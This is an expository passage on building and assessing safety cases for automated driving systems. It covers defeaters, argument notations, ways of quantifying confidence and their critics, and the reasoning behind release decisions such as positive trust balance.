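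Next, the team lists its assumptions. For example, the ADS might estimate how far away an animal is by finding where its feet appear to touch the road, which assumes that the feet are on the road. Suppose a kangaroo 40 metres away is mid-hop, with its feet half a metre off the ground. The line of sight from a camera 1.5 metres high passes through its feet and meets the road at 60 metres (40 × 1.5 ÷ 1.0). The ADS therefore places the kangaroo 20 metres too far away and may brake too late.

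The team then separates the evidence from the inference, so a reviewer can accept the evidence but still reject the inference. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses two claims for this, one for what the evidence is and one for what it means. Here, the first claim is that the ADS avoided every deer and elk in the tests, and the second is that it avoids large animals on Australian roads.

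With the parts separated, each doubt has a clear target. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from one to the other. The team writes down four:

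- Kangaroos hop, so tests with deer and elk may not apply to them (undercutting).
- Other large animals on these roads may also move differently (undercutting).
- Simulated deer may be easier to detect than real ones (undermining).
- A kangaroo may jump out of roadside scrub less than 50 metres ahead, so the claim may not be enough to show that the ADS is safe around animals (undercutting).

The team must now investigate each defeater. They can refute it, confirm it and change the vehicle or the argument, or accept it as a remaining doubt if the risk is small enough. In track tests the ADS hits a hopping dummy, which confirms the first defeater and rebuts the original claim. The engineers switch to radar for measuring distance and repeat all the tests. Crash and wildlife records show that cattle and emus also use these roads, so the team adds tests for them. Recordings of 500 real deer show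 that the ADS detects them as early as it detects simulated ones, which refutes the third defeater.

The fourth has no complete answer. If a kangaroo appears 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, the car will still be going about 45 when it reaches the animal. At 60, the car can stop in 28 metres. The team therefore limits the speed to 60 at dusk and dawn, when kangaroos are most active, and records the remaining risk as a doubt with an owner and a review trigger.

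| Part of the case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ADS brakes for large animals | On sealed rural roads in the Australian ODD, within the speed limits set for it, the ADS avoids kangaroos, deer, cattle and emus visible at least 50 metres ahead |
| Assumptions | None stated | These species make up nearly all the large animals on these roads |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulations and 60 track tests with deer and elk | 3,000 simulations and 200 track tests for each species with the changed ADS, plus crash and wildlife records |
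| Defeaters | None | Hopping and other species: confirmed, then fixed. Easy simulated deer: refuted. Animals leaving scrub at close range: reduced, remainder accepted |
| Owner | None | Head of perception |
| Review trigger | None | Any collision or emergency stop involving an animal, or any plan to extend the ODD |

The owner also needs to know what could change a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about reasoning and evidence from contextual doubts, which concern conditions outside the developer's control. For example, a drought could drive kangaroos to the grass beside the road. More track tests would not reveal this, so the review has to be triggered by observations from the road.

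### Notations for arguments and doubts

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram so that reviewers can see which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is widely used for this. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes its main elements. Goals state the claims, solutions refer to the evidence, and strategies explain how the evidence supports the claims. In the animal example, the top goal would be that the ADS avoids large animals. The strategy would be to argue species by species, with a goal and test reports for each. Other symbols record assumptions and context, such as the ODD.

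Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has a structure similar to GSN's, but a goal is called a claim and a strategy is called an argument (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020). *Assurance 2.0* also recommends adding a side claim wherever an argument depends on a further condition. For example, arguing species by species works only if the list of species is complete, so completeness becomes a side claim that needs its own evidence.

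GSN has a dialectic extension for recording disagreement. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it adds an arrow for challenges, which can point to an element or to a link between two elements. An engineer could use "kangaroos hop" to challenge the link between the deer tests and the goal without disputing the test reports. A large X marks a goal or link that a challenge has refuted. Experts then judge how the refutation affects the rest of the argument and whether to keep the challenge in the final diagram.

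In 2011 Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case into two arguments. The safety argument gives the reasons the system is safe, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use small black squares, called assurance claim points, to show where a confidence argument attaches. For example, a square on the list of hazardous scenarios leads to a separate argument that the list is complete and correct.

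In the animal case, this would keep the main diagram short and move the question of whether the species list is complete into a confidence argument. But a hurried reviewer might read only the main diagram and miss the weakest part of the case.

Using a notation correctly does not make the reasoning good. For example, an engineer could have drawn the original deer argument in correct GSN. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that GSN offers little guidance on whether evidence is sufficient.

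### What three approaches do with an open doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE, in 2020. They want arguments to be indefeasible, which means that the developer has dealt with every known doubt and is confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Known doubts can remain only if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them.

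The method's supporting software, Clarissa/ASCE, enforces part of this. It labels each claim true, false or unsupported, and normally labels a claim true only if all its subclaims and any side claim are true. If an engineer attaches the kangaroo defeater to the argument based on deer tests, the claim about large animals becomes unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the vehicle is safe. Even a note that something seems to be missing has this effect until somebody investigates it. People still have to judge whether the doubt is reasonable.

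A defeater can have its own defeaters. After the switch to radar, the team can answer the hopping defeater by arguing that radar measures distance directly, wherever the animal's feet are. If the evidence supports this answer, the original defeater stays in the case as a comment for later engineers. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a chain of denials achieves nothing, so the answer must contain new information.

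Some engineers reverse the argument, a method called eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim that the ADS will hit a large animal, then try to rule out every way this could happen, such as missing the animal, misjudging its distance, predicting the wrong path or braking too late. They must rule out all of these, because any one is enough to cause a collision. This method forces engineers to think about failure, but their list can still be incomplete. For example, a team that has considered only deer may overlook hopping here too.

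Assurance 2.0 also has a test for weak evidence. Evidence should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, one measure of its weight is

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | not *c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | not *c*)]

Suppose an ADS that can avoid kangaroos has a 95% chance of passing all the deer and elk tests, and one that cannot has a 90% chance. The measure is then 0.03, so passing those tests is almost no evidence that an ADS can avoid kangaroos. If the chances of passing the tests with a hopping dummy are 90% and 5%, the measure is 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to invented probabilities, but the comparison is useful even without numbers.

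Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of diagrams. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes the format, which has columns for the context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-argument. Waymo added the last two to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes. For the deer tests, the limitations entry might be that they cover only two species.

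The counter-argument column lists alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. It works better for disagreements the team has settled than for those still open. An unanswered doubt would have to go under limitations, and the published format has no rule that such a doubt makes the claims above it unsupported.

Waymo checks the table with what it calls a case credibility assessment. Working from the top down, reviewers ask whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the claim of absence of unreasonable risk. Working from the bottom up, they ask whether the evidence is rigorous and covers enough situations. Waymo also checks whether it follows the processes that the case describes. The deer tests would fail on coverage. Waymo's own collision avoidance tests have a similar limit, since they cover only conflicts that other road users start, and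 Waymo relies on other methods for the rest.

Later papers explain who makes these judgements. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that form the branches of Waymo's safety case, including cybersecurity, predicted collision risk and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The method behind each criterion has a formal owner, who reports to a steering committee, and a safety board makes the final decision. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) adds a scoring system. Reviewers score whether a written process supports each claim and whether staff have applied it, then score the status of the evidence separately.

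UL 4600 is a source of doubts from outside the developer's team. Its long lists of prompts include defeaters phrased as questions, such as whether the developer has considered black ice. *Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Mjeda and Botterweck, 2020) describes four classes of prompt in the draft standard. A developer must consider the mandatory prompts but may depart from the highly recommended ones for a substantial reason. The recommended prompts are optional, and the examples are reminders that do not all need an answer. The standard does not prescribe how to test or design the vehicle.

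Wagner and Carlan turned this approach into a template based on UL 4600 and positive trust balance. Their template requires the ADS to meet all its safety performance indicators at release, but allows low confidence in those results because there are so few data. Monitoring must then increase that confidence, and the developer may have to ground the fleet if events contradict the argument. Wagner and Carlan also propose "live" safety cases, in which each claim links to the latest evidence and software identifies which claims a change affects.

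The three approaches treat the scrub problem differently. Under Assurance 2.0, it blocks the case until the team fixes it or accepts the remaining risk as negligible. Under UL 4600 as Wagner and Carlan apply it, the team can release with more doubt if it has a good argument and a way to detect that the argument was wrong. At Waymo, the steering committee and safety board weigh such a limitation along with many other considerations, and can respond by restricting the ODD, the mileage or the number of vehicles.

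A developer would struggle to fully meet the Assurance 2.0 standard at the first release, because nobody can be confident of having found every triggering condition on open roads. The developer could still use the method for a more modest claim, such as that unlisted animals will be rare enough during a pilot with 50 cars. Developers would probably catch more problems by combining UL 4600's prompts with Assurance 2.0's rule that an open doubt blocks the claims above it than by using either one alone.

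### How recorded doubts can mislead

A team that wants to release its vehicle tends to find reasons why the case is sound. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that the tree structure of GSN can encourage this bias, and say the criticism may apply to their tables too. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are therefore separate from those who run the evaluation methods. The experts on each method check the text and a third reviewer looks for bias, though all of them work for Waymo. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also having someone write a countercase, a full argument, made as strong as possible, that the system is unsafe.

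A long list of defeaters can also make a case look more rigorous than it is if the team chose ones that are easy to refute. Engineers who know that the cameras have wipers, for example, will readily record the doubt that a lens might get dirty. The rule that any open defeater blocks the case could make this worse, because a manager under pressure may discourage people from recording the hard ones. A reviewer should be suspicious of a case with 200 defeaters if all were refuted and none led to a change in the vehicle, the ODD or the wording of a claim.

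Outside sources of doubt, whether a standard, a reviewer or software, help with this problem. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports practical experience of using language models to generate defeaters. A model costs little to run and has no stake in the release date, but people must still decide which of its suggestions matter.

Recording more doubts also makes a case harder to review. If a case has 2,000 claims with three defeaters each, and each defeater takes half an hour to review, the whole review would take 3,000 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. The software, meanwhile, may change every month. Reusable arguments reduce this work, as do tools that show which claims a change affects. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes automated analysis of Assurance 2.0 cases. Such tools can find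 a missing subcase or an unresolved defeater, but a person still has to judge, for example, whether a test with a hopping dummy represents a real kangaroo.

Outsiders usually cannot make that judgement because developers seldom publish the complete argument and evidence. Waymo's 2023 paper explains how the company builds its safety case but does not present the case. When a member of a system safety mailing list asked in October 2025 whether an externally verified case for Waymo was publicly available, Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he did not know. Wagner and Carlan have published the first nine levels of their template, but it contains no evidence about a particular vehicle.

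An audit can partly make up for this secrecy. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. This is evidence that Waymo manages its safety case systematically, but it doesn't independently establish that Waymo's answers to particular doubts are correct.

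### Whether recording doubts improves decisions

Direct evidence is limited. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports by Diemert and Joyce, among others, that eliminative argumentation has been used successfully on real systems. These reports show that engineers can use the method in practice. But people who choose a method and then describe their own project are not neutral judges, and a single project cannot show what the team would have decided without the method.

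Favarò and colleagues state that single events have blocked an entire Waymo deployment or led the company to restrict one already under way. Waymo's review process can therefore change a decision, though the paper does not attribute those decisions to doubts recorded in the safety case. Nor does Waymo's low crash rate show that recording doubts improves safety, because the company also has good sensors, extensive testing and years of experience. Favarò and colleagues caution that the quality of a safety argument does not imply the quality of the ADS.

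Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether recording defeaters helps reviewers. They could plant ten known flaws in a safety case and give it to two groups, only one of which had to record defeaters, then compare how many flaws each group found, how many false alarms it raised and whether it would have released the vehicle. A developer can learn something similar from its own incidents by checking whether the safety case already contained the relevant doubt. If so, somebody answered it badly or accepted too much risk; otherwise, the search for defeaters missed it.

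Until such results exist, the main argument for recording doubts is that it takes little effort compared with the mistakes it might prevent. In the animal example, one sentence about hopping led to a track test with a hopping dummy and then to a change of sensor. The sentence would have been useless if nobody had been responsible for following it up.

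## Measuring confidence in the safety argument

A list of doubts shows a reviewer where a safety case might be wrong, but not how much the doubts together should lower confidence in it. Conservative Bayesian inference needs that overall confidence as a number, to set the assessor's starting belief. Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. The calculations are harder to defend the more they rely on judgement rather than counted test results.

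### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A developer who has never tested a pedestrian detector might put its chance of passing a test at 50%. So might a developer who has watched it pass 500 tests out of 1,000. Subjective logic, a method associated with the researcher Audun Jøsang, keeps these two states of knowledge apart. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which sum to 1. After *r* passes and *s* failures, they are

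*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Before any tests, uncertainty is 1, and belief and disbelief are both 0. After 8 passes and 2 failures, belief is 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.17 each. After 800 passes and 200 failures, belief is 0.80, disbelief is 0.20 and uncertainty is 0.002. The 2 in the formulas is a conventional weight for initial uncertainty, and a larger value would make uncertainty fall more slowly.

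To get a single estimate of the pass rate, the analyst has to decide what share of the uncertainty to count in the detector's favour. This share is called the base rate (*a*) and is usually set to one half. The estimate is then *b* + *au*.

Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible pass rate is. The height of the curve at a pass rate *x* is proportional to

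*x*^(*α* − 1) (1 − *x*)^(*β* − 1), where *α* = *r* + 2*a* and *β* = *s* + 2(1 − *a*)

With a base rate of one half, *α* is *r* + 1 and *β* is *s* + 1. The middle 95% of the curve runs from 48% to 94% after 8 passes in 10 tests, and from 77% to 82% after 800 passes in 1,000 tests.

So far this is ordinary Bayesian statistics in different notation. Subjective logic adds rules for combining opinions, including one for evidence that may not be trustworthy. If *t* is the developer's belief that the tests can be trusted, the adjusted opinion is

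belief = *tb*, disbelief = *td*, uncertainty = 1 − *t*(*b* + *d*)

Distrusting a test therefore increases uncertainty about the detector, because it discounts both the good and the bad evidence from that test, but it does not count as evidence that the detector fails.

### How doubts about the data weaken a test result

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies this rule to machine-learned perception. To illustrate the method, suppose a perception system passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. The safety case requires a true pass rate of at least 98%, and the developer wants the whole 95% interval to be above that target.

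The first doubt is whether the labels correctly record what each test image shows. Someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 997 correct. At that error rate of 0.3%, 40,000 tests would include about 120 wrong labels, a large number compared with the 200 recorded failures. The second doubt is whether the images represent what the vehicle will meet on the road. The data supplier puts representativeness at 99.5%.

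The test results alone give a belief of 0.99495, a disbelief of 0.00500 and an uncertainty of 0.00005. The label check gives a trust of 997/1,002, or 0.995. The supplier's 99.5% is not a count, so the developer has to interpret it. One reading is a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, which gives an estimate of 99.5% when half the uncertainty counts in favour. Applying the rule twice gives these results:

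| Doubts included | Best estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of fully trusted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests only | 99.50% | 99.43% to 99.56% | 40,000 |
| Wrong labels as well | 99.25% | 98.2% to 99.8% | 395 |
| Unrepresentative data as well | 98.76% | 96.3% to 99.9% | 131 |

The best estimate still meets the 98% target, but the lower limit of the interval falls below it. The two doubts have raised the uncertainty from 0.00005 to 0.015, the same level a developer would have after only 131 fully trusted tests. Running ten times as many tests on the same data would leave the lower limit at 96.3%. Cutting the uncertainty about representativeness from 1% to 0.1% would raise the limit to about 98%.

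The result also depends on how the developer interprets the supplier's figure and which base rate they use, and testing cannot settle either choice. If the supplier's figure means a belief of 0.995 and a disbelief of 0.005, the estimate is 99.0% and the lower limit is 97.2%. With the original interpretation but a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the estimate is 99.4%. A developer who reports only "98.76%" hides these choices and implies too much precision.

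The rule can also be cruder than a direct analysis. The label check is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.9%, or 350 wrong labels in 40,000. Even if all 350 concealed failures, there would be 550 failures in total and a pass rate of 98.6%, which is higher than the 98.2% in the table. Herd and Burton call for more work on how well the adjusted distributions match the actual statistical uncertainty.

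Their own experiment used a neural network trained on German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 images of construction-site signs, or 98%. After allowing for the small sample and for errors in the network's confidence estimates, they recommend assuming no more than 94%. This lower limit fell to about 91% when they assumed that the test images had 99% coverage of the combinations of light, weather and road condition in the ODD, and to about 70% with 90% coverage. The paper describes its intervals as 95% intervals, but their limits match 99% intervals under the formulas above, so the recommended 94% is more cautious than it appears.

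Opinions based on counts are easy to update, since new passes and failures just add to *r* and *s*. *CUBICS* (2026) and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extend the approach to data collected in operation.

### Estimating a system's failures from its parts

When a vehicle has several sensors, a dangerous failure may require more than one of them to fail at once. A developer can then measure each sensor's failure rate and calculate the rate for the whole system, instead of waiting for the rare occasions when the whole system fails.

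BMW took this approach with its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour and lets the driver look away from the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, using simplified examples, and warn that the numbers are not always realistic. In one example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. With this two-out-of-three voting, an error by one sensor can neither prevent the car from braking nor make it brake for nothing.

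In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated failure probability for each is (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), the same estimate that subjective logic gives with a base rate of one half. This gives *p*₁ = 1/1,002, *p*₂ = 2/1,002 and *p*₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

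*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

This is about 1 in 91,000. A developer who tested only the complete system would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately cuts the data needed by a factor of about 90, which Werling and colleagues round to 100. If no sensor had missed anyone, the factor would have been more than 300.

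The saving depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. The table extends the example to include a shared cause, such as glare and spray from a wet road, that occasionally makes at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian.

| How often a shared cause defeats two sensors | Estimated system failure rate | Reduction in data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
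| 1 in 100,000 encounters | 1 in 48,000 | 48 times |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1 in 9,000 | 9 times |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 1 in 990 | None |

A shared cause of failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters removes nine tenths of the benefit, and there is a 90% chance that it would not appear in the 1,000 tests. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters, the developer would need 300,000 encounters without one, more than three times the number needed to test the complete system. The method saves data only if the developer has some other reason to believe that the sensors fail independently.

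Cameras, lidars and radars work on different physical principles, and in BMW's method engineers also train the software for each sensor on separate data. This helps keep the sensors' errors independent, but it may not be enough. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found that neural networks performing the same vision task can make correlated errors even when they are designed and trained separately, on separate data. Because those networks share a task, the finding applies less directly to a camera paired with a radar. But Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background.

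### Modelling shared causes with a Bayesian network

A developer who knows of a shared cause can include it in the calculation using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each circle is an uncertain quantity, such as rain or a sensor's detection distance, and each arrow shows that one quantity directly affects another. Every quantity has a table or formula giving its probabilities for each state of the quantities that point to it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any combination:

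*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = product over all *i* of *P*(*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ)

The advantage is that each factor needs only a small set of data. Nobody has to observe every combination of weather, speed, sensor error and road surface.

For example, suppose 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Each of two sensors misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters in other weather and once in 50 in heavy rain, and within each kind of weather they fail independently. Each sensor's overall failure rate is 0.00195. Someone who squared that figure would conclude that both fail together once in 263,000 encounters. The network, with arrows from rain to each sensor, gives

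0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.02² ≈ 0.000021

or once in 48,000 encounters, more than five times as often. Rain also makes the road slippery, so an arrow from rain to braking distance would raise the risk further.

The engineers have to find the important causes before they can draw the arrows. Werling and colleagues show how easily a reasonable test plan can miss one. In their artificial example, four factors might affect how early a sensor detects an obstacle: the obstacle's sideways position, its angle, the car's speed and rain. The engineers first run 100 tests, changing one factor at a time and keeping the others at their low setting, and the angle seems not to matter. They then run 96 tests that cover all 16 combinations of high and low settings, and find that the angle matters a great deal at high speed, which the first plan missed because it changed the angle only at low speed.

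Once the network is complete, a computer draws many simulated encounters from it and calculates the risk of injury in each. In an example with a vehicle partly blocking the lane, 100,000 encounters gave a 0.0056% chance of an injury of at least the chosen severity, plus or minus 0.0011%. The car would meet this situation about once in 50 hours, so the estimated rate was about one such injury per 900,000 hours, roughly ten times the permitted rate. Engineers would then run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to find which contribute most to the risk, and use the results to decide what to redesign or where to collect more data.

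The "plus or minus" in this result covers only the randomness of the simulation, and running more encounters would shrink it. It does not cover a missing arrow or wrong assumption in the network. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between failures is hard to estimate because the failures are so rare. A Bayesian network improves on assuming independence when engineers know what the sensors have in common, but it cannot include a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

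### The case against calculating confidence

BMW's calculation estimates how often something fails. Other methods are meant to calculate the probability that each claim in the safety case is true, then combine these probabilities into an overall level of confidence that the vehicle is safe. These methods have attracted the strongest criticism.

In the 2016 NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used subjective logic or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the example its inventors had published, then changed the example to look for cases where the technique gave an implausible answer. They found at least one such case for nine of the twelve.

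One of these cases was a safety argument based on eliminating every hazard on a list, which depends on the list being complete. When the confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A reviewer who looked only at the final figure would hardly notice that confidence in the list had almost disappeared.

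Averaging can hide a gap in the same way. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. Dividing the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Another objection is that many of the inputs are judgements. In one of the twelve methods, analysts rate their confidence on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", and software converts the ratings into probabilities. One example of this method calculates confidence that a computation is correct by averaging confidence in the specification with confidence in the mathematical proof that the software follows it. With equal weights, a perfect proof and a worthless specification would give 50% confidence, even though the software would be useless.

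Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. The methods' inventors usually presented an example with a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past safety cases. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help justify putting a critical system into service.

### The defenders' reply

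Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept many of these criticisms of other methods but not the conclusion that numbers are useless. Their main reply is that most of the absurd results come from applying arithmetic to arguments that were already unsound. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers first resolve the defeaters and check that each claim follows from the ones below it. An argument with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards would fail this check, so reviewers would not calculate a number for it.

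They also multiply by the confidence that the hazard list is complete, instead of averaging it in, because the whole argument depends on the list being complete. If confidence in the claims about individual hazards is 90%, confidence in safety is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. For the useless list, with confidence of 0.01%, the result would be 0.009%.

Multiplying confidence across all claims would give an argument with 20 independent claims, each at 95%, an overall confidence of only 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this kind of calculation but now advise against it as a general method, because it makes confidence very low in any large safety case, almost regardless of how good the argument is. Instead, they choose the formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. Two different kinds of evidence for the same claim can raise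 confidence in it. When each claim covers a separate part of the problem, they use a weighted average.

They consider the divided-claim example contrived because, if a developer splits one test campaign into ten smaller ones, each provides less evidence than the whole, so confidence in each should be below 95%. Their reasoning is correct, but it relies on assessors to lower their figures by the right amount.

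Bloomfield and Rushby point out that words can mislead people too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a serious strategic mistake. As an example of misleading numbers, they cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers worried about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

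The defenders disagree on which numbers to use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider subjective logic and similar theories plausible for judging evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning that connects one claim to another. They endorse Bayesian networks for claims with complicated dependencies, but only if people build each network for the case at hand. A network generated automatically from the safety case would omit the dependencies because the safety case does not record them.

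Their reply deals with the published counterexamples better than with the lack of validation. Checking the logic first keeps reviewers from accepting a bad argument because its calculated confidence is high, but only if they notice that the argument is bad. If they had all overlooked the problem with kangaroos in the animal example, they could have approved the logic and then calculated a high confidence from the deer tests. Nobody has shown that safety cases with higher calculated confidence are right more often. Practitioners also seem unconvinced. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few participants in surveys and experiments on the subject were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

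### When to use a number and when to use a list

A rough number can be enough when the decision does not depend on its exact value. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple way to combine the risk if the safety argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if wrong)

where *P* is the confidence that the argument is right. Suppose an ADS would have 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles if its safety case is right and 1.0 if it is wrong, and human drivers have 0.20. With 95% confidence in the case, the expected rate is 0.069, and most of that comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. The expected rate stays below the human one as long as confidence is above about 82%. If one reviewer is 90% confident and another 97%, they can stop arguing about the difference, at least for this criterion.

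That conclusion also depends on the estimated rate if the case is wrong. If that rate were 3.0 instead of 1.0, confidence would have to be above 94%, and the decision would depend on which reviewer's figure was used. The reviewers would then do better to identify the doubt behind their disagreement than to average their figures.

Numbers are also useful for deciding what to test next. In the perception example, the calculation showed that more tests on the same data would achieve almost nothing, while better evidence that the data represent the road could be decisive. Although the 98.76% figure is unreliable, the calculation is a reliable guide to which evidence would help more.

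A list of doubts is better than a confidence figure when the doubt is about something missing. A figure for data coverage, for example, counts only the combinations in the developer's specification, so it can reach 100% even if the data includes no kangaroos. Writing down the doubt about unknown animals led to the building of the hopping dummy, which reducing confidence by three percentage points would not have done.

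| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Many comparable tests with clear outcomes | A failure rate with an interval |
| Redundant sensors | A calculated failure rate, with and without a plausible shared cause |
| A choice between two ways to spend a testing budget | How much each would change the result |
| A figure that comes from one person's judgement | The judgement, the reasons for it, and the result if it is wrong |
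| An essential claim with no evidence | The gap, which blocks the claim until somebody fills it |
| A hazard that may be missing from the specification | The doubt, its owner and a plan to search for the hazard |

Before relying on a calculated confidence, a reviewer can test the method with extreme inputs, as Graydon and Holloway did. She sets confidence in one essential claim close to zero and recalculates. If the overall figure hardly moves, the method understates the importance of that claim, and she should ignore the figure. She can then vary each judgement over the range that informed people would defend. In the perception example, the lower limit misses the 98% target under either reading of the supplier's claim about representativeness, so the developer needs to check that claim before arguing about how to read it.

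## Deciding whether to release and at what scale

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a vehicle while some doubts in the safety case are unresolved. It also has to decide how many to deploy, because a vehicle that is probably safe may be acceptable in a fleet of 50 but not in one of 5,000. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's safety board approves both a new version and how the company introduces it.

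### What positive trust balance requires

Under positive trust balance, a developer can release a vehicle based on a reasonable expectation of safety if it commits to reducing the uncertainty afterwards. Koopman and Wagner require practicable validation, engineering rigour, feedback from the field and a strong safety culture.

Validation means doing as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable. In a 2020 essay on the same idea, Koopman and Wagner write that dangerous incidents in road tests should be almost too rare to measure by release, and that reaching this point is only a first step.

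A hypothetical campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million recorded miles and 10 million miles of road tests would still leave uncertainty about safety. Even if the road tests include no serious-injury crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.3 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.21. For deaths, the same bound is more than 20 times the US rate. The simulation covers 100 miles for every recorded mile, so it can vary each recorded scene many times. But a hazard that appears once in 100 million miles has a 90% chance of being missing from the road tests. Even if the recordings include it, the developer will probably have no road test to check whether the simulated version is realistic.

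Rigorous engineering does not prove that a vehicle is safe, but it gives some reason to trust the vehicle in situations that tests cannot cover. The developer should show that conventional software follows established standards such as ISO 26262, and that the team has avoided known bad practices in machine learning, which would be a reason to doubt the test results. For example, engineers might accidentally train a model on data they had set aside for validation, which would make its test results look better than its real performance.

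Before release, the developer must show that it can detect near misses and failed procedures, and that somebody will act on them before people are hurt. Koopman and Wagner reject the traditional approach to recalls, in which a manufacturer waits for a clear trend in accidents. If near misses are much more common than crashes, correcting their causes can build confidence in the vehicle's safety before many injuries occur.

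Safety culture determines whether the company will act on bad news. Koopman and Wagner warn against setting low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs, and against using the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect well-known practices in the rest of the vehicle.

They do not specify how much uncertainty is too much. Without such a limit, a developer could use the same reasoning to justify either a pilot or a national launch.

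### How this differs from ISO 21448 and from fixing faults later

According to the contents of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a developer who follows ISO 21448 sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk early on, then evaluates known scenarios before unknown ones. A recommendation for release comes next, followed by the operation phase. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the developer's task as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

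Koopman and Wagner say that people generally take this to mean high confidence before release. If the tail of rare hazards is heavy, the testing needed to reach that confidence may cost more than any developer can afford, even when everything the developer has found supports release.

ISO 21448 and positive trust balance both cover monitoring after release, so the practical difference between them is smaller than it first appears. Under ISO 21448, monitoring checks a conclusion the developer has already reached, whereas under positive trust balance it is part of the justification for release, so a developer whose monitoring does not work cannot justify releasing.

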